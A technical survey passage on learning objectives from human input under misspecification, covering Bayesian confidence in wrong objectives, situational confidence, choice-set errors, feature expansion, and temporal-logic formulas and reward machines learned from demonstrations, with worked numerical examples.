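Combining both remedies leads to the best state. At each check, the person gives the robot a proxy made of only two attributes, the most and the least sensitive, and the robot keeps the others fixed. From (1, 3, 6.7, 6.7), the first pair is revenue and diversity. The robot brings both to 4.8, which raises the utility to 19.3. The second pair is engagement and well-being, which end at 5.2 each, for a utility of 19.98. Two more rounds even out the remaining differences and bring the utility to 20.

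These results are encouraging for short objectives because they show that an objective can omit most of what matters and still be useful for a while. But they depend on the person knowing the current value of every attribute, including community well-being, which the designers left out because they could not measure it. The robot must also let the person change its objective. A readable proxy probably makes the updates easier, because someone who notices that diversity is falling can see that the objective has no term for it and add one.

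*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does something similar with neural reward models. As the language model changes during training, the method retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current language model is likely to produce. Retraining only once every several updates was enough to improve clearly on standard methods in summarisation and chatbot tasks. Reweighting corrects for the shift in the language model's answers, but it cannot supply a preference that the comparisons don't reveal or that the reward model cannot express.

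## What a learner concludes when the intended objective is outside its class, and how it can notice

A learner always returns some member of its hypothesis class, even when the class does not contain the intended objective. A method that picks the best-fitting member gives no sign that the best fit is bad. Even a learner that tracks its own uncertainty can then become almost certain of a wrong objective.

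### Certainty about the wrong objective

A Bayesian learner gives every hypothesis a starting probability. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*. When the intended objective is outside the class, the rescaling hides this, because it distributes all the probability within the class, however badly every member predicted. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out that such a learner compares hypotheses without considering whether any of them is right.

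Suppose that a robot arm carries a cup past a woman at a table with a laptop on it. She can correct the arm by pushing it down, away from the laptop or away from her body. The robot considers two objectives: to keep the cup close to the table (A) or away from the laptop (B). What she wants is for the cup to stay away from her body (C), which isn't in the class. She corrects the arm ten times, and each time she pushes it away from her body. With invented probabilities and equal starting odds, the learner gets:

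| Objective | Probability of one such push | Probability of all ten | Posterior without C | Posterior with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close to the table | 0.3 | 0.0000059 | 98.3% | 0.002% |
| B: away from the laptop | 0.2 | 0.0000001 | 1.7% | 0.00003% |
| C: away from her body | 0.9 | 0.35 | not in the class | 99.998% |

Each push multiplies the odds of A over B by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so the odds are about 58 to 1 after ten pushes and would be more than 3,000 to 1 after twenty. More data of the same kind only make the learner more confident in an objective that the woman doesn't have.

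The learner can notice the problem from the pushes themselves. If A were right, she would push the arm away from her body about three times in ten, and the chance of ten such pushes in a row would be about 6 in a million. The posterior doesn't show this, because it depends only on how A compares with B, and B makes the pushes even less likely.

Statisticians have known about this behaviour for decades. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses as data accumulate. If the model is correct, this set contains only the truth. If not, it may contain several hypotheses, and the posterior may never settle on a fixed division between them. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk with linking the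 set to the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly one distribution predicts another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often people do $x$, and $q(x)$ is how often they would do it if the hypothesis were true. The divergence is zero if the two always agree and grows as they differ more. The posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest divergence.

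Suppose that the woman pushes the arm away from her body 90% of the time in the long run, as C predicts, and that we treat the other two directions as one outcome. The divergence of A is then $0.9\ln(0.9/0.3)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.7)\approx 0.79$, that of B is about 1.15, and that of C is zero. Without C, the posterior therefore settles on A. A is only the least bad predictor available, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is good enough to act on.

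The result also holds for more flexible classes that still exclude the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a similar theorem for classes that no finite list of numbers can describe. Which member is closest can also depend on the situations in which the data arise. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies learners whose own actions influence what they observe, and finds that the posterior concentrates on whichever models are closest given how often each action has occurred so far. A robot that settles on A and begins to carry cups low may therefore receive different corrections and move on to a different wrong objective.

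### Inferring the fit along with the objective

Bobu and colleagues use the poor fit as a warning. They assume that people are noisily optimal, which means that people tend to choose trajectories with a low cost but sometimes choose worse ones. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.) If $\Phi(x)$ lists the feature totals of trajectory $x$ and $\theta$ lists the weights on them, the probability that a person demonstrates $x$ is

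$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta)=\frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(x)}}{\sum_{x'}e^{-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(x')}},$$

where the sum runs over all the trajectories that the person could have chosen. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to many and adds the number $\beta$, which sets how closely people follow the objective. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach perfect optimality.

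Suppose that there are three possible trajectories, with costs of 0, 1 and 2 under some hypothesis. The formula gives these probabilities:

| $\beta$ | Person picks the trajectory with cost 0 | Person picks the trajectory with cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A high $\beta$ best predicts the person's choice if they pick the trajectory ranked best under the hypothesis, while $\beta=0$ predicts it best if they pick the one ranked in the middle. A low estimate of $\beta$ therefore means that the choice looks close to random under this hypothesis.

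Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot update a joint belief about $\theta$ and $\beta$ after each input, and they call the inferred $\beta$ its *situational confidence*. Multiplying all the weights by ten and dividing $\beta$ by ten would leave every probability the same, so they only allow weight vectors of norm 1, which makes $\beta$ comparable across hypotheses.

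In the cup example, the learner can now consider that the pushes have nothing to do with the table or the laptop. With $\beta=0$, each of the three directions has probability 1/3, which predicts the woman's pushes slightly better than A does. If the learner starts with even odds between $\beta=0$ and the ordinary $\beta$, it ends up 85% sure that the pushes are random with respect to A and B. Its belief in A falls from 98% to 57%, close to its initial 50%, because all objectives predict the same behaviour at $\beta=0$ and the pushes therefore give no evidence for one over another.

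Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask for clarification if $\beta$ is low under every hypothesis. They suggest that a robot that receives occasional corrections could ignore the ones it cannot explain. It could also plan for the average over its whole belief, in which case unexplained input hardly changes what it does.

### Demonstrations and corrections on a robot arm

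To test the method on demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people to guide a robot arm with seven joints by hand. The arm held a cup of coffee, which participants moved from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's objective could combine three features: efficient movement, distance to the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers allowed 19 combinations of weights and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100. Because it is impossible to sum over all possible trajectories, they summed over 1,500 computed ones instead.

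| Instruction to participants | Feature in the class? | Inferred objective |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right one with high $\beta$, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | None stood out, and $\beta$ was very low |
| Keep the cup away from your body (different starting point) | No | "Avoid the laptop" with high $\beta$, from some demonstrations |
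| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from a single demonstration, the right one from all 12 |

With the different starting point, some paths that led away from the participant's body also stayed clear of the laptop. When shown such a path, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their body, and their demonstrations produced the warning. All 12 together gave a low $\beta$, with "avoid the laptop" slightly ahead. Reading the objective would not reliably catch this error, since a rule against carrying coffee over a laptop seems sensible.

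The last instruction produced a false alarm. The robot's feature adds up the distance to the table over the whole path, so the best path drops straight to the table and then moves along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which the robot classed as noisy even though they were trying to do what the feature describes. Evidently, a person reading the word "table" in an objective can understand it differently from how the robot computes it.

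Corrections have to take effect while the arm is moving, which leaves no time for the full calculation. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate $\beta$ from how efficiently the person pushed:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}.$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, and $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The number of dimensions of the push, $k$, and the weight on effort, $\lambda$, are constants. Suppose the only known feature is the cup's distance from the table, and the person pushes with 3 units of force downwards and 4 sideways. The squared size of the push is 25, but 3 units straight down would have had the same effect on that distance, with a squared size of 9. The difference is 16. A person who wanted the cup lower would hardly have pushed so hard sideways. If the person instead pushes 3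 units down and only 0.8 sideways, the difference is 0.64 and $\hat\beta$ is 25 times as high.

The method first appeared in Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*. In the paper's example, a woman pushes the robot's arm away from herself. The push also changes the arm's distance to the table, so an ordinary learner infers that she wants the arm closer to the table. With the new method, the robot uses $\hat\beta$ to estimate the probability that a correction concerns a feature in its model, and it learns less when this probability is low. To calibrate the estimate, the researchers told 12 people what to correct and recorded their corrections. The average $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot's model included the relevant feature (p = 0.0017).

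They then recruited 12 participants for a study in which the robot learned during the task. The robot carried the cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and participants had to correct it. Each problem came in two versions, with the relevant feature either included in the robot's class or missing from it. Every participant tried both a robot with a fixed $\beta$ and one that estimated it. The researchers measured regret as the difference in features between the actual and the desired trajectory. Estimating $\beta$ led to significantly lower regret when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two methods did equally well when it was included.

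In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated $\beta$ (p = 0.0046). They did not rate the robot that used it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because a robot can avoid learning the wrong objective without learning the right one. The study had only 12 participants, ten of whom had a technical background.

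### Why a richer class is harder to catch out

A robot can explain an input fairly well with the wrong objective and mistake the remaining misfit for noise, which Bobu and colleagues consider perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. This is more likely in a richer class, where some hypothesis may fit almost any input. They argue that only more, and more varied, input can help, because eventually no single wrong hypothesis will explain all of it.

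Suppose, as a rough model, that each wrong hypothesis has a one-in-three chance of explaining any given correction well, independently of the others. Its chance of explaining ten corrections is then 1 in 59,049. In a class of ten wrong hypotheses, probably none will explain all ten, and the misfit is obvious. In a class of a million, about 17 will, and the learner has no reason to suspect a misfit. After twenty corrections, the expected number falls to 0.0003, and the learner can notice the misfit again.

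When a small class excludes the objective people want, the failure is more likely to show up in the data. This is a reason to restrict the class even if nobody reads the learned objective. But the experiments covered only simple movements with a few features, so they don't show how well this warning works for larger trees or programs.

Another limitation of the method is that a low $\beta$ does not show whether the class lacks the intended objective or the person does not behave as the formula assumes. For example, the gradual lowering of the cup gave much the same signal as a missing feature would.

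### When the model of the person is wrong

Even if the class contains the intended objective, a wrong assumption about how people act on it can mislead the learner.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) let $f$ map each reward function to the behaviour the learner's model predicts, and $g$ map it to the behaviour that actually results. The learner observes $g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the intended reward, and looks for a reward $R_h$ with $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a model that would be reliable if it were correct, an error in the model is harmless only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward. Two rewards can count as equivalent if, for example, they rank all policies in the same order.

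Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures how large the resulting error can be. It uses a STARC distance that runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for opposite rankings. The discount factor is the number a reward's value is multiplied by for each step of delay. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor, or about how the environment responds to actions, no standard model of behaviour can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

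Suppose a reward function gives 990 points for entering the kitchen and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. For someone with a discount factor of 0.99, entering and then leaving one step later is worth 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0. If the function also subtracts 10 for each further step inside, longer visits are worth 0 too. These terms never affect that person's behaviour, so a learner that assumes 0.99 cannot rule them out. But if the person's real discount factor is 0.98, and a robot uses the same factor to plan, a one-step visit is worth 990 − 980 = 10 points. If the terms are a thousand times larger, it is worth 10,000. The robot may then keep walking in and out of the kitchen for no reason that anyone would recognise.

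For methods that assume noisy optimality with a guessed $\beta$, a wrong guess is harmless by comparison, because it only rescales the learned reward and does not change the ranking of policies.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they also start with a bad case. If actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations there is a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose reward is far from the one the learner infers. But this person has to deviate from the model at precisely the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

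Hong and colleagues then prove that the error stays in proportion under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this requires that if raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{real behaviour}\,\|\,\text{assumed behaviour})\big],$$

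where the constant $c$ is larger the more strongly the condition holds. Halving the divergence between the model and the person therefore halves the bound on the squared error.

The guarantee can be very loose. For a person with a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by a formula that depends on both discount factors, the number of actions and the largest possible reward. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, four actions and a largest reward of 1, the bound is 400, which is far too high to be useful. They also found a simple navigation task that violates the condition, and they warn that relying on the bound there could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing.

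Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, they simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the effects of their actions or were still learning. They also collected flights from ten real people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. They gradually changed the learner's model from a near-optimal pilot to an imitation of these people. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model became more accurate, and in these experiments small errors in the model never led to large errors in the reward.

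In these experiments, however, the learner only had to infer one number, such as the position of the landing pad or the value of reaching a goal, so it could not add spurious kitchen terms. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* allows every possible reward function, including many that are hard to tell apart. It suggests that restricting the rewards might avoid some of the negative results, but only if the restricted class contains the true reward. A short readable objective may therefore be less sensitive to mistakes about human behaviour than an unrestricted one, if it can express what people want.

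### Options that the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed a plain, cheaper bag with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two bags will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

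Suppose that the robot expects shoppers to buy the bag they prefer 90% of the time. If the shopper buys the flashy bag ten times, the odds in favour of a taste for flashy packaging are $9^{10}$ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. If the robot knew that the shopper saw only one bag, it would learn nothing about their taste, because anyone would have bought that bag. Each purchase had a probability of 0.9 under the hypothesis that the shopper likes flashy packaging, so the fit is excellent and $\beta$ shows no sign of a problem. But someone who reads the objective "pay more for fewer peanuts" would probably become suspicious.

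Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid worlds with lava, running 24 tests for each kind of error. They compared the resulting policy with the one the robot would have learned if it had known the person's real options. When the best option was available to the person and the robot knew about it, the average regret was close to zero. The robot did slightly worse if it overlooked some of the person's options, and slightly better if it imagined extra ones. They also prove that these two effects cancel out if the robot is equally likely to mistake either set of options for the other and the person would choose the same option from both.

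When the person lacked the best option, the results were worse. If the robot's list included everything the person could do, plus better options that weren't available to them, the average regret was 0.23. If the robot also overlooked some of the person's real options, the average rose to 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7. In one such case, the person could choose only between two long paths through lava and picked the slightly better one. The robot thought shorter paths with less lava had been available, so it concluded that the person liked both long paths and lava.

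Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of assumed options, because the person's choice is then less likely to be the worst of them. This guards against learning the exact opposite of the truth, but not against the mistake with the peanuts, which comes from assuming too many options. In that case the robot would do better to ask the shopper whether they had seen the other bag.

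### Enlarging the class

Changing the feature set can help when the class is missing a feature, but it will not correct a wrong assumption about the shopper. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of updating the proxy along the way relies on a person who knows which attribute to add. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets the robot ask for the missing feature. When a correction leads to a $\beta$ below a set threshold, the robot requests *feature traces*, which are movements from a situation where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. For example, to teach the robot about the laptop, a person repeatedly places the arm above the laptop and moves the arm away in different directions.

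A trace contains many comparisons, because the feature should be stronger at every earlier point than at every later one. A trace of 21 positions gives 210 pairs, and ten traces give 2,100. The robot learns from another 90 pairs that all the traces have similar starting values and similar ending values. It trains a small neural network on all these pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula, with feature values in place of rewards. It then adds the network's output to its list of features with a weight of zero, and returns to the original correction to learn the proper weight.

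The researchers tested six features on a real robot arm, including keeping the cup upright and keeping a suitable distance from people, and ran a user study in simulation. Their method needed less human input than a network that learned from demonstrations and raw positions, and its learned rewards generalised better. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to people who teach each feature separately before demonstrating the whole task, which also reduced the data needed. The networks had trouble learning from positions and orientations together because of accidental correlations between them, so the 2020 tests used only one or the other.

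The enlarged objective is still a weighted sum, and the teacher can name its new term. But a network with about 6,000 learned numbers computes that term. An inspector can see how much weight "distance from the laptop" has, but not whether the network measures that distance. Testing this is easier than testing an entire neural reward model, since it is clear what the output should be at any position. The researchers tested it by comparing the learned feature with the correct one at 10,000 positions of the arm.

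Another option is to learn a reward without assuming any particular features, as *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) does. When the robot had only one of the two features that mattered, this approach did as well as or better than feature-based methods, including the one with feature traces. When the robot had all the relevant features, the approach did worse on at least one task, because it first had to learn which ones mattered. The resulting reward also has no list of terms for an inspector to check.

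*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) uses a language model to propose features missing from the learned reward. The method, ALGAE, alternates between identifying a feature that might matter to the user and checking whether a reward that includes it explains the demonstrations better. It recovered missing features, and its trajectories matched the users' true rewards better than those of several alternatives. Adding features one at a time also avoids fitting many unnecessary ones at once. Written rubrics for language models can grow in a similar way during training.

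Naming features in words keeps the objective more readable than the other approaches do, because the objective remains a list of terms that a person can go through. But the class can only grow to include features that the language model generates, and each addition makes the list longer. Checking a proposed feature against demonstrations also cannot separate features that always occur together. If every demonstrated path that avoids the user's body also avoids the laptop, "distance from the laptop" will pass the check. The user could still reject it when reading the list, because they know which one they meant.

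## Logic formulas and automata learned from demonstrations

A weighted sum of features cannot express that one thing must happen before another. If a robot should wash the cat's bowl before filling it, it gets the same total when it fills the bowl first and then washes it. Temporal logic and reward machines can express such rules, and several methods learn them from demonstrations.

### One household task in three notations

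Suppose a robot has to feed the cat. It must wash the bowl before filling it, and it must never open the front door, because the cat would escape.

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, builds formulas from *propositions*, statements that are either true or false at each time step. A *labelling function* works out from the state of the world which propositions are true. As in the formula for the jet, $\mathbf G$ means "always" and $\mathbf F$ "eventually". $p\,\mathbf U\,q$ ("$p$ until $q$") means that $q$ becomes true at some step and $p$ is true at every step before that. The task becomes

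$$\mathbf G\,\neg\text{door}\;\wedge\;\mathbf F\,\text{food}\;\wedge\;(\neg\text{food}\;\mathbf U\;\text{washed}).$$

If the robot adds food at step 2 and washes the bowl at step 3, the last clause is false, and so is the whole formula.

Signal temporal logic, the language of the jet formula, replaces propositions with thresholds and adds time windows. Let $d$ be the opening of the door in centimetres, $f$ the food in the bowl in grams and $w$ the seconds of rinsing so far, with time in minutes:

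$$\mathbf G_{[0,60]}(d\le 5)\;\wedge\;\mathbf F_{[0,30]}(f\ge 50)\;\wedge\;\big((f\le 1)\;\mathbf U_{[0,30]}\;(w\ge 20)\big).$$

An engineer can also grade an evening by the formula's *robustness*, which *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) describes as a number that is positive when a signal satisfies the formula and shows by how much. The first clause's robustness is the smallest value of $5-d$ during the evening, and the second's is the largest value of $f-50$. When clauses are joined with "and", the robustness of the whole is the smaller of their values. Leaving the washing clause aside, if the robot keeps the door shut, the first clause has a value of 5, so the robot must put at least 55 grams in the bowl to maximise the robustness of both. If the engineer measures the door in millimetres instead, the first clause has a value of 50 and the robot must serve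 at least 100 grams, though neither amount is based on what the cat needs.

A *reward machine* is a small automaton that moves between states as events happen and pays a reward for each move:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl dirty | Robot washes the bowl | Bowl clean | 0 |
| Bowl dirty | Robot adds food | Failed | 0 |
| Bowl clean | Robot adds food | Cat fed | 1 |
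| Bowl dirty or clean | Front door opens | Failed | 0 |
| Cat fed | Front door opens | Failed | −1 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged and gives no reward. If events happen one at a time and later rewards are not discounted, the total reward is 1 for every evening that satisfies the LTL formula and 0 for every other evening. The designer could also add a reward of 0.2 for washing the bowl, but the formula cannot express such a reward.

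Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* that, in tasks of limited length, reward machines can encode any reward that depends on the history of labels and takes finitely many values. Their proof builds a machine with a separate state for each step of every possible trajectory. Three propositions allow eight combinations per step, so a ten-step task has about a billion possible label sequences, and nobody could read a machine that large. An engineer who wants a readable objective has to limit the number of states, which brings back the approximation error.

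### Scoring a formula against random behaviour

Successful demonstrations alone cannot rule out a formula that is too weak, since a formula that permits everything fits any demonstration. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues solve this by asking how surprising the demonstrations would be if the demonstrator had acted at random (*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, 2017). Their method takes a model of how actions change the environment, a set of demonstrations of equal length and a list of candidate formulas. It returns the candidate with the highest posterior probability (the maximum a posteriori estimate).

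For each candidate, let $p$ be the share of the $n$ demonstrations that satisfy it, and $q$ the probability that random actions would satisfy it. The posterior is roughly proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, where

$$\text{score}=n\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]\quad\text{if } p\ge q.$$

The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's success rate and that of chance. Candidates with $p<q$ get a probability of zero, because the method assumes that demonstrators do at least as well as chance. Suppose that someone demonstrates the cat task five times and once forgets to wash the bowl. With invented values of $q$, the scores are:

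| Candidate | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Random actions satisfy it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything goes | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0 |
| Never open the door | 5 of 5 | 50% | 3.5 |
| Never open the door, and feed the cat | 5 of 5 | 10% | 11.5 |
| The same, but wash the bowl first | 4 of 5 | 2% | 13.2 |

The full task wins by odds of about 5 to 1, although one demonstration violates it.

If the same demonstrations satisfy two formulas and one implies the other, the stricter formula never scores lower. Without a limit on the candidates, the highest-scoring specification would be "do exactly what one of these five demonstrations did", which is useless in a new kitchen. Restricting the candidates to a short list prevents this, so the restriction is needed for generalisation as well as readability.

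Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use the same fact to speed up the search. They order the candidates by implication and start from the strictest. If a candidate fits no more demonstrations than one of its stricter neighbours, it cannot score higher, so the algorithm skips the slow calculation of $q$.

In their experiment, a robot moves on a grid with lava, water, drying tiles and charging tiles. It already knows that it must reach a charging tile and avoid lava. Five demonstrations are meant to teach it not to recharge while wet. A small grammar over the four tile colours generates 930 candidates. The search took about 95 seconds, calculated $q$ for only 172 of them, and returned

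$$\mathbf H\big((\text{yellow}\wedge\mathbf P\,\text{blue})\Rightarrow(\neg\text{blue}\;\mathbf S\;\text{brown})\big).$$

These operators describe the past. $\mathbf H$ means "always so far", $\mathbf P$ means "at least once so far" and $\mathbf S$ means "since". Yellow is a charging tile, blue is water and brown is a drying tile. The formula means that whenever the robot is on a charging tile and has been in water at some point, it has not been in water since it last dried off. This is exactly the intended rule, but the experiment was favourable because it supplied every relevant colour and included the right formula on the list.

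The robot can then join the new rule to the old one with "and". The combined formula gives a reward only if both parts are true, whereas the result of adding two reward functions depends on their relative scales. Even a single learned reward can fail when the environment changes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward for recharging without touching lava. It worked on the original grid, but after they removed one charging tile, the path with the highest reward led through the lava. The formula still forbids that path. If no path satisfies both rules, however, the combined formula doesn't specify which one the robot should break.

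The scoring can rank tasks wrongly when actions can go wrong, because it ignores that possibility. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, consider an agent that slips on its way to a charging tile and fails its task. A person watching can still guess what it was trying to do, but the original method ranked the true task below two of its parts and below having no task at all. Here again, a wrong model of behaviour misled a learner whose class contains the right answer. The corrected method made the true task more than three times as likely as each alternative.

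They also tested the correction on six demonstrations of the charging task, one of which failed because of slips. The true specification ranked first among eight candidates. The second-ranked candidate left out the rule about lava and was about 160,000 times less likely. But the researchers had picked the eight candidates by hand, and they describe how to choose candidates and prior probabilities as open problems.

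### Templates and priors

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, do without a model of the environment. Their input is a set of demonstrations, each translated into propositions and labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. Every candidate formula joins clauses from three templates:

| Template | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $\mathbf G\,\tau$ | The front door stays shut |
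| Eventually | $\pi\rightarrow\mathbf F\,\omega$ | If the cat is at home, the bowl gets food |
| Order | $\pi_1\rightarrow(\neg\omega_2\;\mathbf U\;\omega_1)$ | If the bowl is dirty, no food until it is clean |

Learning then means choosing which clauses to include. Before seeing any data, the learner gives each possible "always" or "eventually" clause an 80% chance of being in the formula. Shah and colleagues tried three priors for the order of subtasks. The first puts all subtasks in one fixed sequence, the second allows several separate sequences with no order between them, and the third allows sequences that branch like a tree. With eight subtasks and one thing to avoid, the second prior covers about 200 million formulas.

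The score favours formulas with more clauses. A formula with $N$ clauses has $2^N$ combinations of true and false clauses, which Shah and colleagues treat as equally likely in the absence of other knowledge. An acceptable demonstration that makes all $N$ clauses true is therefore evidence for the formula in proportion to $2^N$. If ten demonstrations satisfy both a formula with three clauses and one with five, each demonstration favours the longer formula by a factor of 4, and all ten together favour it by a factor of about a million. A demonstration that violates a formula cancels about four that satisfy it. When the researchers tried a score without the bonus for length, it favoured simple formulas that every demonstration satisfied but that contained little information about the task.

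A clause earns the same bonus whether it is hard or trivial to satisfy. Even if the robot cannot reach the skylight, "never open the skylight" still doubles the score with every demonstration. In Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' method, the clause would add nothing to the score, because random actions satisfy it too.

There are too many formulas to score every one, so the search is a random walk that visits formulas roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Shah and colleagues drew 10,000 samples, which took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. The result is a distribution over formulas, so the robot can also report a probability for each formula, although only relative to the others that the templates can express.

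Six people gave 71 demonstrations of laying a dinner table. The true specification was to keep both wrists away from the centrepiece, place the pieces that the meal required, and put down the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With the second prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the third prior and all 71 demonstrations, the top formula had one extra clause, that the fork must come before the spoon. People had happened to place the fork first in all but four demonstrations. Shah and colleagues argue that extra orderings like this one constrain the robot more than necessary but do not make it behave incorrectly.

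Their other test gives more reason to worry about extra clauses. A mission commander judged 24 simulated air-combat exercises on three objectives, such as losing no more than 25% of friendly aircraft. On exercises held out from training, the learned formulas predicted these judgements with F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Recurrent neural networks scored 0.48 to 0.53 because they predicted the most common outcome. Each training run used only 18 exercises, so the comparison mainly shows that a small class of formulas helps when data are scarce.

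Shah and colleagues then read the formulas. The one for keeping losses low contained the right clause about friendly aircraft. It also required shooting down 75% of the enemy fighters and releasing the strike aircraft's weapons, because these events often occurred in exercises with few losses. Such clauses cause a few wrong grades when the formula is only used to grade exercises, but an agent that pursued it as its objective would have to attack to satisfy a formula meant only to keep losses low. The researchers could tell from the formula alone that these clauses were unnecessary, but they already knew what the objective was supposed to be.

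### From a formula to a plan

A planner must track how far the task has progressed. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) describes the usual solution, which is to turn the formula into an automaton and combine it with the model of the environment. Each state of this *product* pairs a state of the environment with a state of the automaton, for example "in the kitchen, bowl clean". If the flat has 20 positions and the automaton has four states, the product has 80 states. If the robot instead remembered every move, with four to choose from at each step, there would be over a million possible histories after ten steps. Ordinary planning and reinforcement learning algorithms work in the product because the current pair contains all the history that matters to the objective.

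A model checker is a program that searches such a product exhaustively. It can prove that a policy never reaches the "failed" state, or calculate the probability that it does. The proof is only as reliable as the formula and the model of the flat.

Learning a policy for a formula is harder when no model is available. The designer must choose how much reward to give in each state of the product. Shao objects that existing methods with guarantees need a great deal of data, and that it is unclear how to set their key parameters in practice. Shao's thesis develops an algorithm that provably finds the best policy and learns from fewer samples.

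In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), the robot learns individual behaviours from labelled demonstrations, and the user supplies the formula only after training, when the robot is in use. The demonstrations need not include the longer sequences that the formula specifies, so a user could reorder the robot's chores by editing a line they can read.

### Facts that nobody named

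Every formula about the cat so far would accept a bowl of chocolate, which is poisonous to cats, if the labelling function counts chocolate as food. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) states the general condition that the labels must preserve enough information about the history to determine the reward. If a good evening and a bad one produce the same sequence of labels, no formula or reward machine over those labels can distinguish them. More demonstrations don't help, because the labelling function removes the difference before the data reaches the learner.

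Someone therefore has to name the relevant facts in advance. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) calls this reliance on a predefined labelling function a critical bottleneck of earlier work, and learns reward machines from unlabelled states instead. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) addresses the related problem of inferring the machine from an optimal policy when the learner can see neither the rewards nor the machine's states. Such methods require less from the engineer, but an inspector may have to work out that "state 2" means that the bowl is clean.

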